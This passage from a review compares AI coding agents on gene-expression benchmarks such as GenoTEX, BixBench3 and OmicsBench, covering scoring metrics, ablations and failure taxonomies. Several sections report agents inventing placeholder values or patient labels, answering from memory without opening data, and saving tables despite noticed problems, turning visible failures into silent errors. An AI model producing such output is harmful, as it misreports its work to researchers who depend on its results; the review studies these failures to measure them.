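MetaHQ is also useful because it does not force every sample into a group of cases or controls. If a user asks for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, the database can return four codes:

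- 1 for samples with cardiomyopathy or one of its subtypes
- 0 for samples with a broader label, such as "heart disorder", which may or may not mean cardiomyopathy
- −1 for samples with an unrelated label, such as liver cancer
- 2 for samples that curators marked as controls in a cardiomyopathy study

These codes would make the disagreement about the liver cohort GSE77627 visible. Suppose curators had labeled its samples as INCPH, cirrhosis and control, and the ontology listed INCPH, but not cirrhosis, as a type of portal hypertension. A search for portal hypertension would then return the 18 INCPH samples with code 1, the 22 cirrhosis samples with −1 and the 14 controls with 2. The user could see that the cirrhosis samples are not healthy controls and decide what to do with them. A code of −1 means only that the label names a different disease, so these patients could still have high pressure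 in the portal vein.

For searches of whole studies, Hicks and colleagues give a study any label that at least one of its samples has, except when the source is Gemma. This helps users find studies of a disease, but copying the study's label to all its samples would mislabel the controls as patients.

### How 95% and 33% can both be right

A system can read every sample description correctly and still get a low CSC, because the benchmark also requires it to decide who counts as a case. Szczepaniak and Wren's 95.0% accuracy for condition is therefore compatible with GenoMAS's CSC of 32.61% for trait data. In GSE77627, a labeling system that returned "INCPH", "cirrhosis" and "normal liver" for the right samples would be 100% accurate. If an agent then coded cirrhosis as a control, its trait column would correlate at only 0.42 with the reference.

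A system that reads samples one at a time may mislabel one patient and get the next one right, but a coding agent writes one function for the whole study, so a wrong search term can affect every patient. This is how GenoAgent's search for "breast cancer" left every tumor in the brain metastasis study without a label.

Averages over samples and averages over studies can also differ. Suppose a system correctly labels every sample in ten studies of 600 but mislabels every sample in ten studies of 30. It is right on 95% of the samples but only half of the studies. CSC is an average over studies, so a small study counts as much as a large one.

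CSC also multiplies three terms, which turns several moderate losses into a large one. Take a study with 100 patients and 100 controls, whose reference has columns for the trait, age and sex. An agent finds the trait and sex but misses age, and it drops 20 people from each group. Among those who remain, it gets 95% of the disease labels right in each group and makes no mistakes about sex. The correlation is 0.90 for the trait and 1 for sex, so:

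- Attribute Jaccard = 2/3 = 0.67
- Sample Jaccard = 160/200 = 0.80
- average correlation = 0.95
- CSC = 0.67 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.51

The score is 51%, although 95% of the disease labels in the table are correct.

Liu and colleagues' scores for GenoAgent also set a lower limit on how well the values themselves agreed. Dividing its average trait CSC of 32.28% by its average Attribute Jaccard of 46.81% gives 0.69. The correlations, weighted by overlap, must have averaged at least 0.69, because missing samples can only reduce the overlap further. GenoAgent's values therefore agreed fairly well with the reference where the two had columns and samples in common. This average includes age and sex, so agreement on the disease could have been lower.

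### A fair comparison

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to give a labeling system and a coding agent the same language model, the same GEO cohorts and a written definition of a case for each trait. They should include some cohorts that do not record the trait, where the correct answer is to return no labels.

Two experts would classify every sample as case, control, excluded or unknown without seeing any system's output, and a third would settle their disagreements. The labeling system would name each sample's condition, and a fixed second step would use the definition to convert those names into the same four categories. The coding agent would write its usual function and assign each sample to one of the four categories.

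The researchers would score only the trait column, not age or sex. For each study, they would report the percentage of cases and the percentage of controls that each system labeled correctly, counting missing labels as errors, and then average each percentage over studies. The two experts' rate of agreement before the third stepped in would show how well careful people do on the same task. Any labels MetaHQ already has for the chosen samples could save some work, but the experts would still need to check them against the definition.

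Repeating the test without the definition would show how many errors come from not knowing what counts as a case. The researchers could also join each system's labels to the experts' gene data and run the same regression on both, to see how much the remaining mistakes change the list of genes.

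## What helps more, a newer model or a structured workflow?

Developers can improve a coding agent with a better language model or a better harness, and Liu and colleagues' tests on GenoTEX offer some evidence on both. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, the GenoMAS harness scored 44 points higher on F1 than the general-purpose agent Claude Code. Replacing Sonnet 4 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 inside Claude Code raised F1 by 39 points. Adding the two gains would predict an F1 of 92% for GenoMAS with Sonnet 5, but they can't simply be added, and Liu and colleagues did not report results for that combination.

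### How GenoMAS works

GenoMAS grew out of GenoAgent, which Liu and colleagues modeled on a human research team. In GenoAgent, a Project Manager assigns the work, a Data Engineer cleans the data and a Statistician runs the regression. A Code Reviewer checks their code, and a Domain Expert handles questions about biology. All five agents run on the same language model.

GenoMAS keeps these roles but has separate data engineers for GEO and TCGA files. It also uses three models. Claude Sonnet 4 writes most of the code, OpenAI's o3 plans the steps and reviews the code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the Domain Expert. For a study from GEO, the work goes like this:

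1. **Assignment.** The coordinating agent checks which of the studies it needs are already clean and sends the others to the GEO agent. A study that appears in several problems therefore needs cleaning only once.
2. **Guidelines.** The GEO agent receives written instructions that cover the order of the work, the conditions for optional steps and the reasons to stop. They are close to the guidelines that the bioinformaticians followed when they made the reference datasets.
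3. **Action Units.** The work is divided into small tasks called Action Units, such as loading the file, extracting the clinical notes or converting probes to genes. A model drafted these units from the guidelines, and people then corrected them.
4. **Planning.** Before each unit, the agent reads the record of everything it has done so far. It can then go on to the next unit, revise an earlier one, skip an optional one or finish. If it goes back ("retracts"), the program restores the data to their earlier state but keeps the record of what went wrong. The number of retractions is limited.
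5. **Coding.** The model writes code for one unit at a time. Its prompt includes the guidelines, the record of earlier steps and the source code of a library of functions for this kind of data.
6. **Review.** The program runs the code, and the Code Reviewer approves or rejects it after seeing the output and any error message. The reviewer can't see earlier reviews of the same step, which is meant to keep one bad review from influencing the next. The programming agent may ignore advice it disagrees with. The loop ends with an approval or after a fixed number of rounds, typically one to three.
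7. **Expert advice.** For units that require biology, such as encoding the trait, the Domain Expert writes the code itself, working from a summary of the study instead of the full programming history. If the code crashes, the error goes back to the same expert.
8. **Stored code.** The system saves approved code and can reuse it for the same unit in another study.

Suppose the GEO agent encodes the toy asthma study by searching for "asthma" and finds no patients. The error may only become apparent when the agent joins the clinical and gene tables and every row drops out. The agent can then return to the trait unit, reread the summary and search for "AS", whereas a fixed script would continue with an empty table.

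Something similar happened with GSE123088, a study used for the trait obesity. The agent wrote functions to convert the notes but did not run them, because it wrongly concluded that it lacked the clinical file. Several steps later it found the omission in its record and ran the functions.

Liu and colleagues also tracked how often GenoMAS reused code on its first 50 cohorts. After an initial period, it reused stored code in about 65% of steps, which saved 57.8 minutes in total. Reuse makes sense for finding the expression table, but it is less useful, and possibly risky, for encoding the trait.

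### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues removed parts of GenoMAS one at a time and ran the benchmark again. A failed run has an F1 of zero, so dividing the overall F1 by the success rate gives the average F1 on completed problems, which is in the last column:

| Version of GenoMAS | Success rate | F1 | F1 on completed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.78% | 60.48% | 61% |
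| No planning | 89.59% | 51.27% | 57% |
| No Domain Expert | 85.24% | 47.57% | 56% |
| One review round | 91.76% | 46.61% | 51% |
| No review | 56.23% | 24.98% | 44% |

Removing review lowers performance the most, but this test probably exaggerates the value of having a second agent check the code. In GenoMAS, the programming agent corrects its code in response to a review. Without a review, it may get no chance to fix a crash, while even a simple coding agent normally gets that chance. Liu and colleagues describe the corresponding test of GenoAgent as a comparison with "no self-correction". A fairer test would remove the reviewer but still show the programming agent its own error messages.

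The version with one review round is more informative because it can fix crashes. It completes 92% of the problems, only seven points below the full system, but its F1 is 14 points lower. Further rounds therefore seem to correct mistakes in code that would have run anyway.

GenoAgent gained much less than GenoMAS from extra rounds. With OpenAI's o1 in every role, its F1 rose from 38.96% with one round to 41.39% with the full number of rounds. GenoMAS may benefit more because it has a better reviewer, but each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

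The GenoTEX paper also reports that GenoAgent's F1 fell to 14.58% without a reviewer, but this figure isn't comparable with the full system's 41.39%. Without the reviewer, the AUROC is 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which makes sense only if failed problems counted as zero. The full system's score seems to leave them out. If failures count as zero for both, F1 drops from about 32% to 15%.

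The "no planning" version of GenoMAS still has the guidelines and Action Units but has to go through them in a fixed order. This fairly rigid workflow reaches an F1 of 51.27%, and planning, which lets agents skip steps or go back, adds nine points. Without planning, agents also got stuck in loops of errors, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.38 to $0.48.

Removing the Domain Expert lowers performance by 13 points. This test also removes Gemini 2.5 Pro from the system, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing the role and how much from losing the model. GenoAgent provides some evidence that the role matters, because its Domain Expert ran on the same model as the other agents, and removing it still lowered F1 from 41.39% to 33.76%.

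None of these tests removes the guidelines, the function library or the table of gene synonyms. These three parts may be the most valuable in GenoMAS, since they contain the benchmark's own rules for cleaning the data. They are also the easiest to give to another agent, because they are text, code and data files.

### A reviewer that approved and rejected the same code

A review is only useful if it catches the mistake. Liu and colleagues describe two GenoAgent runs with identical settings that produced opposite verdicts on the function that searched the brain metastasis study for "breast cancer" and left every tumor without a label.

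In one run, the reviewer rejected the function and correctly pointed to the histology field. In the other, the reviewer remarked that the data might not contain the search terms but approved the code. It also suggested assuming that breast cancer was present, or using a default value. Following that advice could have labeled all the lung tumors as breast cancer.

More review rounds would not have fixed the second case, because an approval ends the loop and extra rounds only help after a rejection. One alternative is to require two independent approvals. If a reviewer misses a certain mistake half the time, two reviewers would both miss it a quarter of the time, provided their errors are independent. Two copies of the same model probably miss some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

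Liu and colleagues found other reviews that contradicted earlier advice or contained technical errors. They suspect that training with human feedback makes models weight the latest instruction more heavily than consistency with their earlier judgments. They didn't test this explanation, and randomness in the model's output could also produce two different verdicts.

GenoMAS's reviewer runs on o3, a newer model than GenoAgent had in these tests, but it also misses serious mistakes. For example, GenoMAS saved one table with random patient labels and another that used intestinal damage as the label for a brain disease. The review prompt covers whether the code runs and follows the instructions and, for biomedical steps, also whether the inferences are reasonable. It doesn't require a specific check, such as comparing the number of cases with the study's summary.

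### Detailed instructions without the rest of the harness

If GenoMAS's instructions account for most of its advantage, another agent should do well with the same text. In the best test of this, Liu and colleagues gave GenoMAS's guidelines and Action Unit instructions to Biomni, running on Claude Sonnet 4. Biomni also has 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases of its own.

Even with written instructions, Biomni completed only about half of the problems and had an F1 of 14.82%, compared with 52.98% for GenoMAS with Sonnet 4 in every role.

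However, this test doesn't show how much the instructions helped, because there is no matching score for Biomni without them. Liu and colleagues did compare a general prompt with a detailed one in their six-agent test on three hypertension cohorts, with discouraging results. Claude Code kept the manufacturer's probe numbers under both prompts. Its labels for the liver study GSE77627 were further from the reference under the detailed prompt, because it coded cirrhosis as a control instead of a separate class. That change lowers the correlation from 0.85 to 0.42.

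The detailed prompt let agents skip steps and apparently didn't define what counts as a case of hypertension. A prompt with that definition and a few mandatory checks might have helped more.

The older systems in the early GenoTEX trial also failed despite detailed instructions, but Claude Code's results with Sonnet 5 suggest that newer models can make much better use of written guidance.

### Claude Code on the whole benchmark

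In the October 2026 version of the GenoMAS paper, Liu and colleagues report two runs of Claude Code on all 1,384 problems. Each run started from the raw files and had to produce the final list of genes. The two runs used the same instructions and differed only in the model and its thinking settings.

| Harness | Model | Success rate | F1 | F1 on completed problems | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
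| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | 12.14% | 8.53% | 70% | $0.70 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 99.42% | 47.34% | 48% | $0.35 |
| GenoMAS | Sonnet 4 in every role | 96.34% | 52.98% | 55% | $0.73 |
| GenoMAS | Three models | 98.78% | 60.48% | 61% | $0.38 |

The newer model almost eliminated failed runs. With Sonnet 4, Claude Code completed 168 problems and failed on 1,216, while with Sonnet 5 it failed on eight. Sonnet 5 also cost half as much per problem, although each problem took longer (483 seconds instead of 340).

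But a completed run with Sonnet 5 was less likely to have the right genes. Its average F1 on completed problems was 48%, compared with 70% for Sonnet 4. A researcher can easily notice when Sonnet 4 fails, because it mostly produces nothing. Sonnet 5 nearly always produces a list of genes, so the researcher has to check whether the list is right.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and GenoMAS with Sonnet 4 both complete nearly every problem, which makes them useful to compare. GenoMAS's F1 is six points higher, despite the older model. The full version of GenoMAS, which uses three models, is 13 points ahead. Liu and colleagues conclude that better models have largely solved getting the code to run but have not closed the gap in accuracy.

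That is a fair description of the scores. It is less clear whether the workflow makes the analysis more accurate in general, because GenoMAS's tools follow the same conventions as the reference.

Sonnet 5 may also have been able to think for longer. The Sonnet 4 run limited thinking to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), while the Sonnet 5 run used a high-effort setting in which the model decides how long to think. When Liu and colleagues turned off extended thinking for Sonnet 4 inside GenoMAS, its F1 fell from 52.98% to 21.92%, so some of the 39-point gain in Claude Code may come from the thinking settings rather than the newer model.

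### Did the older model complete only the easy problems?

Sonnet 4 averaged 70% on the problems it completed, but it completed only 168, and these may well be easier than the rest. Its higher average therefore doesn't mean that it analyzes data better than Sonnet 5. If Sonnet 5 also scored 70% on those 168 problems, its average on the other 1,208 it completed would be about 44%. It would then match Sonnet 4 on the easier problems and do far better on the others, where Sonnet 4 produced nothing.

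GenoTEX seems to contain some very easy problems. With DeepSeek R1 in every role, GenoMAS completed only 13.94% of the benchmark but had an F1 of 13.45%. That is an average F1 of 96% on completed problems, slightly above the 95.26% that the full version of GenoMAS reaches on data already cleaned by experts. Unless the figures are wrong, R1 must have completed problems in which cleaning the raw files caused almost no loss in F1.

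The cancer problems that use TCGA's uniform files may well be among Sonnet 4's 168, especially since a simple rule separates tumors from normal tissue. Problems that need only one study may also be easier to complete. There are 383 problems with no condition or with age or sex as the condition, which could account for all 168.

But the number of conditions alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 70% and 48%. The full version of GenoMAS scored 66.37% on problems without a condition and 59.86% on those with one, a difference of less than seven points.

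Systems with low success rates also don't always score high on the problems they complete, because the average score depends more on which problems those are than on how many there are. Biomni completed about half of the benchmark and averaged 28% on those problems, while GenoMAS with Sonnet 4 and no extended thinking completed 68% and averaged 32%.

Crashes can also raise the average by removing bad analyses from it. For example, an analysis that involves a second trait is likely to crash if the table still has probe numbers. A weaker model may give up, while a stronger one may add the missing conversion or may work around the error by using every column. Both responses raise the success rate, but the workaround replaces a visible failure with a silent error.

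Liu and colleagues could separate these explanations by comparing the two models on the 168 problems that Sonnet 4 completed, using results they presumably already have. If Sonnet 5 scores about 70% on them, those problems are easier than the rest. If it scores much lower, the newer model is making mistakes that the older one avoided.

### Is the 44-point gap due to the harness?

With Sonnet 4, GenoMAS scored 52.98% and Claude Code scored 8.53%. Liu and colleagues write that the two share a model, guidelines and metrics, so the gap is "attributable to the GenoMAS scaffold" (its harness).

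The same paper also gives a different explanation for Claude Code's low success rate. It argues that the setup must have been adequate, since Sonnet 5 completed nearly every problem with it, and concludes that the failures reflect Sonnet 4's limited ability. But Sonnet 4 completed 96% of the problems when run in GenoMAS, so it was not simply too weak for the task. Unlike Sonnet 5, it needed more help than Claude Code gave it. The gap between Claude Code and GenoMAS therefore depends on the model as well as the harness, and it might be much smaller with Sonnet 5.

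Nearly all of the gap comes from failed runs. On the problems it completed, Claude Code averaged 70%, compared with 55% for GenoMAS, though the two averages cover different problems. The 44-point gap is therefore good evidence that GenoMAS helps Sonnet 4 reach the end of a long analysis, but not that it makes the completed analyses more accurate.

It would help to know why Claude Code failed on the other 1,216 problems. Some of its analyses could be correct but saved to the wrong path or in the wrong format, which also counts as a failure. These errors would be much easier to fix than a failure to read the data, and GenoMAS has ready-made functions that help prevent them.

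The phrase "GenoMAS scaffold" also covers many different things, and Liu and colleagues don't specify which of them Claude Code had:

| Resource | GenoMAS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Action Unit instructions | Yes | Not specified |
| Library of functions for GEO and TCGA files | Yes | Not specified |
| Gene-synonym table | Yes | Not specified |
| Known gene-trait links from Open Targets | Yes | Not specified |
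| Separate reviewer with several rounds | Yes | Not specified |
| Reuse of studies that are already clean | Yes | Not specified |

Liu and colleagues write that Claude Code had the "same GTA task inputs" (gene-trait association) as the other systems but no "task-specific scaffold". The inputs could include the two gene databases. The lack of a scaffold suggests that Claude Code had neither the function library nor the review system. It can still correct its own code after an error, as coding agents normally do.

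If Claude Code lacked the library, it had to write its own functions for reading series matrix files, while GenoMAS had tested ones. The comparison is still legitimate for two complete products, and a user who wants to analyze GEO data would be right to prefer GenoMAS over Claude Code with Sonnet 4. But it can't show that planning and review account for the 44-point gap, because giving Claude Code the same functions might have closed much of it.

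Comparing GenoMAS with GenoAgent gives a better estimate of what the design contributes. Both have expert guidelines, function tools, a reviewer and a Domain Expert, and Liu and colleagues ran both on Sonnet 4. GenoAgent scored 43.63%, and the single-model version of GenoMAS scored about nine points higher. That gain comes from the changes between the two systems, which include the planning, the code memory and probably some improvements to the tools. Using three models instead of one adds another 7.5 points.

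The choice of model makes a large difference inside GenoMAS, because a structured workflow cannot make up for a model that is unable to carry it out. With one model in every role, F1 was 45.53% for o3 and 43.82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 13.45% for DeepSeek R1 and 6.52% for Qwen 3 235B, which completed 9% of the problems.

### An evaluation by the system's own developers

Liu and Wang worked on both GenoTEX and GenoMAS, so they knew in detail what scores well on the benchmark. GenoMAS's instructions and tools also implement rules similar to those used to create the reference datasets, which gives it an advantage over systems that follow other reasonable rules.

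Liu and colleagues also write that frequent failures in converting probes to genes led them to expand GenoMAS's synonym dictionaries and add platform-specific strategies. These changes are normal software development and probably make the tool more useful for GEO data. But if the errors came from benchmark cohorts, some of GenoMAS's score reflects tuning to the benchmark. As far as anyone knows, Claude Code's developers had no chance to tune it this way.

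Six of the reported success rates are impossible with 1,384 problems but match a whole number out of 82. GenoMAS with Sonnet 4 has a rate of 96.34%, which matches 79 out of 82. With 1,384 problems, 1,333 successes would be 96.32% and 1,334 would be 96.39%. The rate for the full version of GenoMAS matches 81 out of 82, and Biomni's matches 44 out of 82. The other three rates are for single-model versions. Claude Code's rates, however, match 168 and 1,376 out of 1,384.

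One possible explanation is that some of the success rates come from a sample of 82 problems, while the F1 scores may cover the whole benchmark. For the full version of GenoMAS, the F1 scores for problems with and without a condition average to 60.48% when weighted by the 1,252 and 132 such problems in GenoTEX, but no split of 82 problems gives that average.

The main finding about Sonnet 4 would hold even if the true sample was 82 problems, because the 95% confidence interval for GenoMAS's success rate would be about 90% to 99%, far above Claude Code's 12%. The six-point lead over Claude Code with Sonnet 5 would be much less certain. If F1 varies between problems with a standard deviation of 35 points, an average over 82 problems has a margin of error of nearly eight points.

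### GenoMAS on other teams' benchmarks

To show that GenoMAS is not just fitted to GenoTEX, Liu and colleagues also tested it on two benchmarks that other groups had developed. ScienceAgentBench asks an agent to write a program that produces a certain result, such as a figure or a trained model. On its 27 bioinformatics tasks, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
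|---|---|---|
| GenoMAS | 17 | 63.0% (44.2–78.5%) |
| Public self-debugging agent | 12 | 44.4% (27.6–62.7%) |
| One attempt, no repairs | 10 | 37.0% (21.5–55.8%) |
| Up to two repairs | 8 | 29.6% (15.9–48.5%) |
| Public general-purpose agent | 7 | 25.9% (13.2–44.7%) |

GenoMAS solved the most tasks, but the intervals are wide. Its lead was statistically significant over three of the four other methods, but not over the public self-debugging agent (p = 0.227). The method that allowed up to two repairs solved fewer tasks than the single-attempt method, although both used the same model. A chance to fix errors should not normally make an agent worse, so this difference gives some idea of how noisy the results are.

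GenoMAS had two advantages besides its workflow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code in all the methods except the general-purpose agent, but GenoMAS also used GPT-5 for planning and review and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the Domain Expert. Liu and colleagues also disclose that GenoMAS's repair loop received the pass-or-fail results of its attempts on the benchmark's own test, which a scientist with a new dataset wouldn't have. They therefore caution that the intervals describe these 27 tasks and don't guarantee similar results on new ones.

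In the other benchmark, DiscoveryBench, an agent analyzes a dataset and states a finding in words. A language model then scores the statement from 0 to 100 on how well it matches the correct finding. The 20 biology tasks are about the evolution of freshwater fish and the spread of non-native plants. In nine of them, the question reveals so much of the answer that a model can score about 70 without looking at the data. On the other 11, GenoMAS scored 29.4, compared with 13.6 for a simpler agent that could repair its code and 8.1 for the benchmark's own agent.

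On DiscoveryBench, removing planning lowered GenoMAS's score to 11.1, while removing review left it at 30.3. This is almost the reverse of GenoTEX, where review mattered far more than planning. Liu and colleagues explain that the main difficulty on DiscoveryBench is choosing the right analysis, whereas on GenoTEX it is getting a long series of steps to run. Their explanation is plausible, and it means that developers should find out where an agent fails before they add another reviewer.

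The exact scores mean little with only 11 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the code and acted as the judge, and when it compared the correct answers with themselves, it gave them an average of only 85 out of 100. The planning result is still encouraging for GenoMAS, because the 18-point drop is much larger than the variation of roughly five points between runs of the judge.

These tests make it less likely that GenoMAS's whole advantage comes from knowledge of GenoTEX's conventions. But they provide little evidence about trait encoding, because an agent can plan a good analysis of fish evolution without being able to determine whether a patient with cirrhosis should be counted as a case of hypertension.

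### The runs that are missing

Sonnet 5 is the newest model for which a non-exhaustive search found GenoTEX results. The search found no independent study that varied the model and the harness separately.

The most useful next test would be to run GenoMAS with Sonnet 5 in every role. A score only slightly above Claude Code's 47.34% would mean that the newer model makes most of the workflow unnecessary, while a score well above 60.48% would mean that the workflow still adds something the model lacks. At GenoMAS's current average of $0.38 per problem, running the whole benchmark costs about $530, so cost is unlikely to prevent the test.

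A second run would give Claude Code the function library, the gene databases and the Action Unit instructions as ordinary files, without the planning system or the reviewer. Comparing this run with GenoMAS would show what the interaction between agents contributes. Comparing it with the existing Claude Code run would show how much the files help, provided the existing run did not have them.

Researchers could also score the intermediate tables each agent produces. The review *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) notes that GenoTEX includes expert workflows and intermediate files as well as reference genes. Comparing Claude Code's trait columns with the experts' would show whether Sonnet 5 reads clinical notes better than earlier models, or only writes code that crashes less often.

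Which option helps a laboratory more today depends on whether someone has already built a workflow for its kind of data. GenoMAS has the best published score on GenoTEX and costs about as much per problem as Claude Code with Sonnet 5. That cost excludes the human work of writing the guidelines, testing the functions and correcting the Action Units. Where no workflow exists, starting with a newer model in a general-purpose harness takes much less work than building one, but the model's high success rate is weak evidence that its results are correct.

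## Do other tests of biological data analysis find the same failures?

GenoTEX is one benchmark from one team, so its results could partly reflect that team's choices. Six other benchmarks from 2026 cover different kinds of biological data, and most show a similar pattern. Agents now usually open the files and finish the analysis, but they often get the wrong answer. They also make some of the same mistakes, such as inventing values and failing to act on warning signs they notice. But these benchmarks provide very little evidence about encoding the trait, because their samples mostly come with clear labels.

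### What the agents receive

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, an average of 67 GB per study. Each agent also received a research objective and instructions on which methods to use. It had to recreate files from the original study, such as a table of gene counts, and a program compared the agent's files with the published versions.

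*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) also starts from published studies but splits each analysis into subtasks, typically seven. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time in a single session, and many build on earlier answers.

Two benchmarks from the company LatchBio test single steps of an analysis. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents snapshots of real single-cell analyses, taken just before a particular step, and has them carry out that step. *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) does the same for epigenomics, the study of chemical marks on DNA and how tightly cells pack it.

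*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, OpenAI, 2026) uses simulated datasets with realistic flaws. The prompt states which quantity to estimate, but the agent has to find the flaws and choose the method.

The questions in Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) have answers that don't depend on anyone's analysis. For example, an agent may have to identify the virus in a patient's sample from RNA data, and a separate laboratory test has already confirmed the answer.

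| Benchmark | Size | Input | Length of a task | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench3 (August) | 20 tasks, 138 files | Raw data | 6.8 hours on average | Close match to the published file | 48%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OmicsBench (October) | 97 tasks, 662 subtasks | Study data with descriptions | Up to 3.6 hours on average, depending on the agent | Partial credit against an answer key | 57%, Claude Opus 5 |
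| GeneBench-Pro (June) | 129 problems | Simulated, flawed data | 3 to 13 dependent decisions | Every value within a tolerance | 37.1%, GPT-6 Astra |
| EpiBench (June) | 106 problems | Snapshot before a step | One step | Every field correct | 45.0%, GPT-5.5 |
| scBench (February) | 394 problems | Snapshot before a step | One step, usually 10 minutes at most | Answer within a tolerance | 52.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
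| BioMysteryBench (April) | 99 questions | Raw or lightly processed data | One question | Match with a known fact | 82.6% on 76 questions and 29.6% on 23 harder ones, Claude Mythos Preview |

These scores aren't comparable across benchmarks. For instance, OmicsBench gives partial credit, while GeneBench-Pro fails an answer if a single value is wrong. Most of the scores come from the benchmarks' own papers, so newer models may do better, especially on scBench. The exact BioMysteryBench figures are from the news site The Decoder.

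The GeneBench-Pro score comes from OpenAI's later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Li and Ho's paper reported 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% for its Pro version, but the announcement lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is therefore about five points, not the eight you would get by using the paper's figure.

BixBench3's grading resembles CSC. For a table of expression values, the program multiplies a score for the genes, a score for the samples and a measure of how well the values agree. The table passes if the product is at least 0.80. A table that scores 0.92 on all three fails, because 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.78. Unlike CSC, this product falls if the values are on the wrong scale, because Koch and colleagues use Lin's concordance correlation instead of Pearson's.

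Experts rated 25 of the agents' files, and the benchmark's 0.80 threshold is the average score of the files they considered mostly accurate or better. Some of those files presumably scored below the average, so the benchmark probably fails some work that a biologist would accept.

### How BixBench3 and OmicsBench classify failures

To find out why runs failed, Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review all 260 of them. This "process judge" received the task, a shortened log of the agent's actions, the agent's description of its methods, the scores and previews of the output files. It could give each run up to ten tags and needed concrete evidence for each one. These are the categories:

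| Category | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Environment setup failure | Could not get a necessary tool or reference file to work |
| Input misinterpretation | Misread the data, for example by confusing samples |
| Incomplete data | Analyzed fewer samples, conditions or genes than the task specified |
| Wrong method substitution | Used a different method from the required one |
| Method misconfigured | Used the right method with the wrong settings, comparison or filter |
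| Synthetic or placeholder output | Wrote made-up, dummy or empty values |
| Output format violation | Used the wrong file name, columns, data type or units |
| Premature termination | Stopped before writing all the required files |
| Inefficient analysis | Wasted time, for example by repeating finished steps |
| Repetitive retry loop | Kept repeating a failing command without a new approach |

The three best models received 31 to 51 tags each over the 20 tasks, or about two per run. The two worst received 102 and 117, or more than five per run.

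Koch and colleagues found that premature termination was 2.0 times as common in the lowest-scoring group of runs as in all runs, and retry loops were 2.2 times as common. Setup failures, incomplete data and synthetic output were also more common in that group. Misconfigured methods were less common, probably because an agent has to get fairly far into a run before it can misconfigure a method. Of the 65 runs in the highest-scoring group, only one stopped early and none got stuck in a retry loop.

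Models with more tags had much lower scores, but this doesn't show that the tags are accurate. The judge had access to the scores, which may have led it to tag more problems in low-scoring runs.

Shaked and Nagisetty used the same ten categories for OmicsBench and added three, for answers with too many items, too few items or items chosen by the wrong criterion. Their judge, Claude Opus 5, tagged the failed attempts on a sample of 150 subtasks. The most common failure for every agent was submitting far more or far fewer results than the subtask required, which made up 25 to 71% of the tags, depending on the agent. An attempt could receive several tags, so these are not percentages of failed attempts.

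BixBench3 has no category for this failure. If one of its agents returned 200 genes instead of 20, the judge would have to tag it as a misconfigured method or leave it out. Comparing tag frequencies therefore can't show whether agents make this mistake more often on one benchmark than on the other.

Shaked and Nagisetty also looked for failure types without deciding on categories in advance. The judge described each failure in a sentence that left out the names of genes and diseases, and a program grouped similar sentences. The resulting 12 types cover 42% of failed attempts and belong to five families. Their shares of the grouped attempts vary by agent:

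- The agent submitted more than the subtask asked for: 37 to 55%.
- It replaced the subtask's criterion with its own: 22 to 34%.
- It used a different procedure: 10 to 16%.
- It relied on prior knowledge instead of the data: 3 to 15%.
- It submitted too little: 4 to 12%.

These ranges leave out xAI's Grok 4.3, which behaved very differently. In half of its grouped failures, it answered from memory without opening the data, compared with at most 7% for any other agent. In the analysis with fixed categories, synthetic or placeholder output made up 20% of its tags and at most 7% of any other agent's.

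When Opus 5 tagged 100 attempts twice, the two sets of tags agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But Shaked and Nagisetty did not compare its tags with human judgments, so Opus 5 could have made the same mistakes both times.

The failures on GEO data correspond only partly to these categories:

| Failure on GEO data | Closest category | In the newer tests |
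|---|---|---|
| Reading a series matrix file as an ordinary table | Input misinterpretation | Loading problems have mostly faded, but the files are easier |
| Keeping probe numbers instead of gene symbols | Output format violation | Wrong column names still occur |
| Using a cohort that lacks the trait | None | Hardly tested |
| Coding patients as controls | None | Hardly tested |
| Inventing patient labels | Synthetic or placeholder output | Recurs |
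| Noticing a problem but saving the table anyway | None | Recurs |

### Loading the files

The newer agents have much less trouble opening files than the first systems tested on GEO. Muralidharan and colleagues report that agents tested on EpiBench often found the right files and calculated useful intermediate results before they went wrong.

Agents still struggle with very large datasets. In BixBench3, the average score was 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data but only 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. This matters little for GenoTEX, whose series matrix files are at most 100 MB.

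The newer tests also make loading easier. Many scBench problems use .h5ad files, which store the measurements, the notes on each cell and the gene names in one object, already matched up. A single command opens the file, so an agent doesn't have to search for a marker line or find a second file that matches probes to genes.

OmicsBench agents get even more help. In a published example about kidney cells, the file descriptions specify which fields contain the gene symbols and cell types. The general instructions also tell the agent to inspect a file's columns and first few rows before writing code to process it. Several of the early failures on GEO data came from skipping that step, and OmicsBench can't show whether newer agents would do it without a reminder.

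Unfamiliar data formats may still lower accuracy. In scBench, average accuracy was 59.1% on data from the CSGenetics platform but 26.4% on data from MissionBio. Workman and colleagues attribute the gap partly to nonstandard data structures and a lack of public documentation. But a larger share of the MissionBio problems are about differential expression, the hardest category (19 of 81, compared with one of 42 for CSGenetics), so some of the gap would probably remain even if the formats were the same.

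### Working out what the data are

An agent can load a table correctly and still misunderstand what a row represents. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 25 EpiBench problems by hand and found cases where agents used the wrong unit, the wrong statistic or the wrong data layer (a version of the same measurements).

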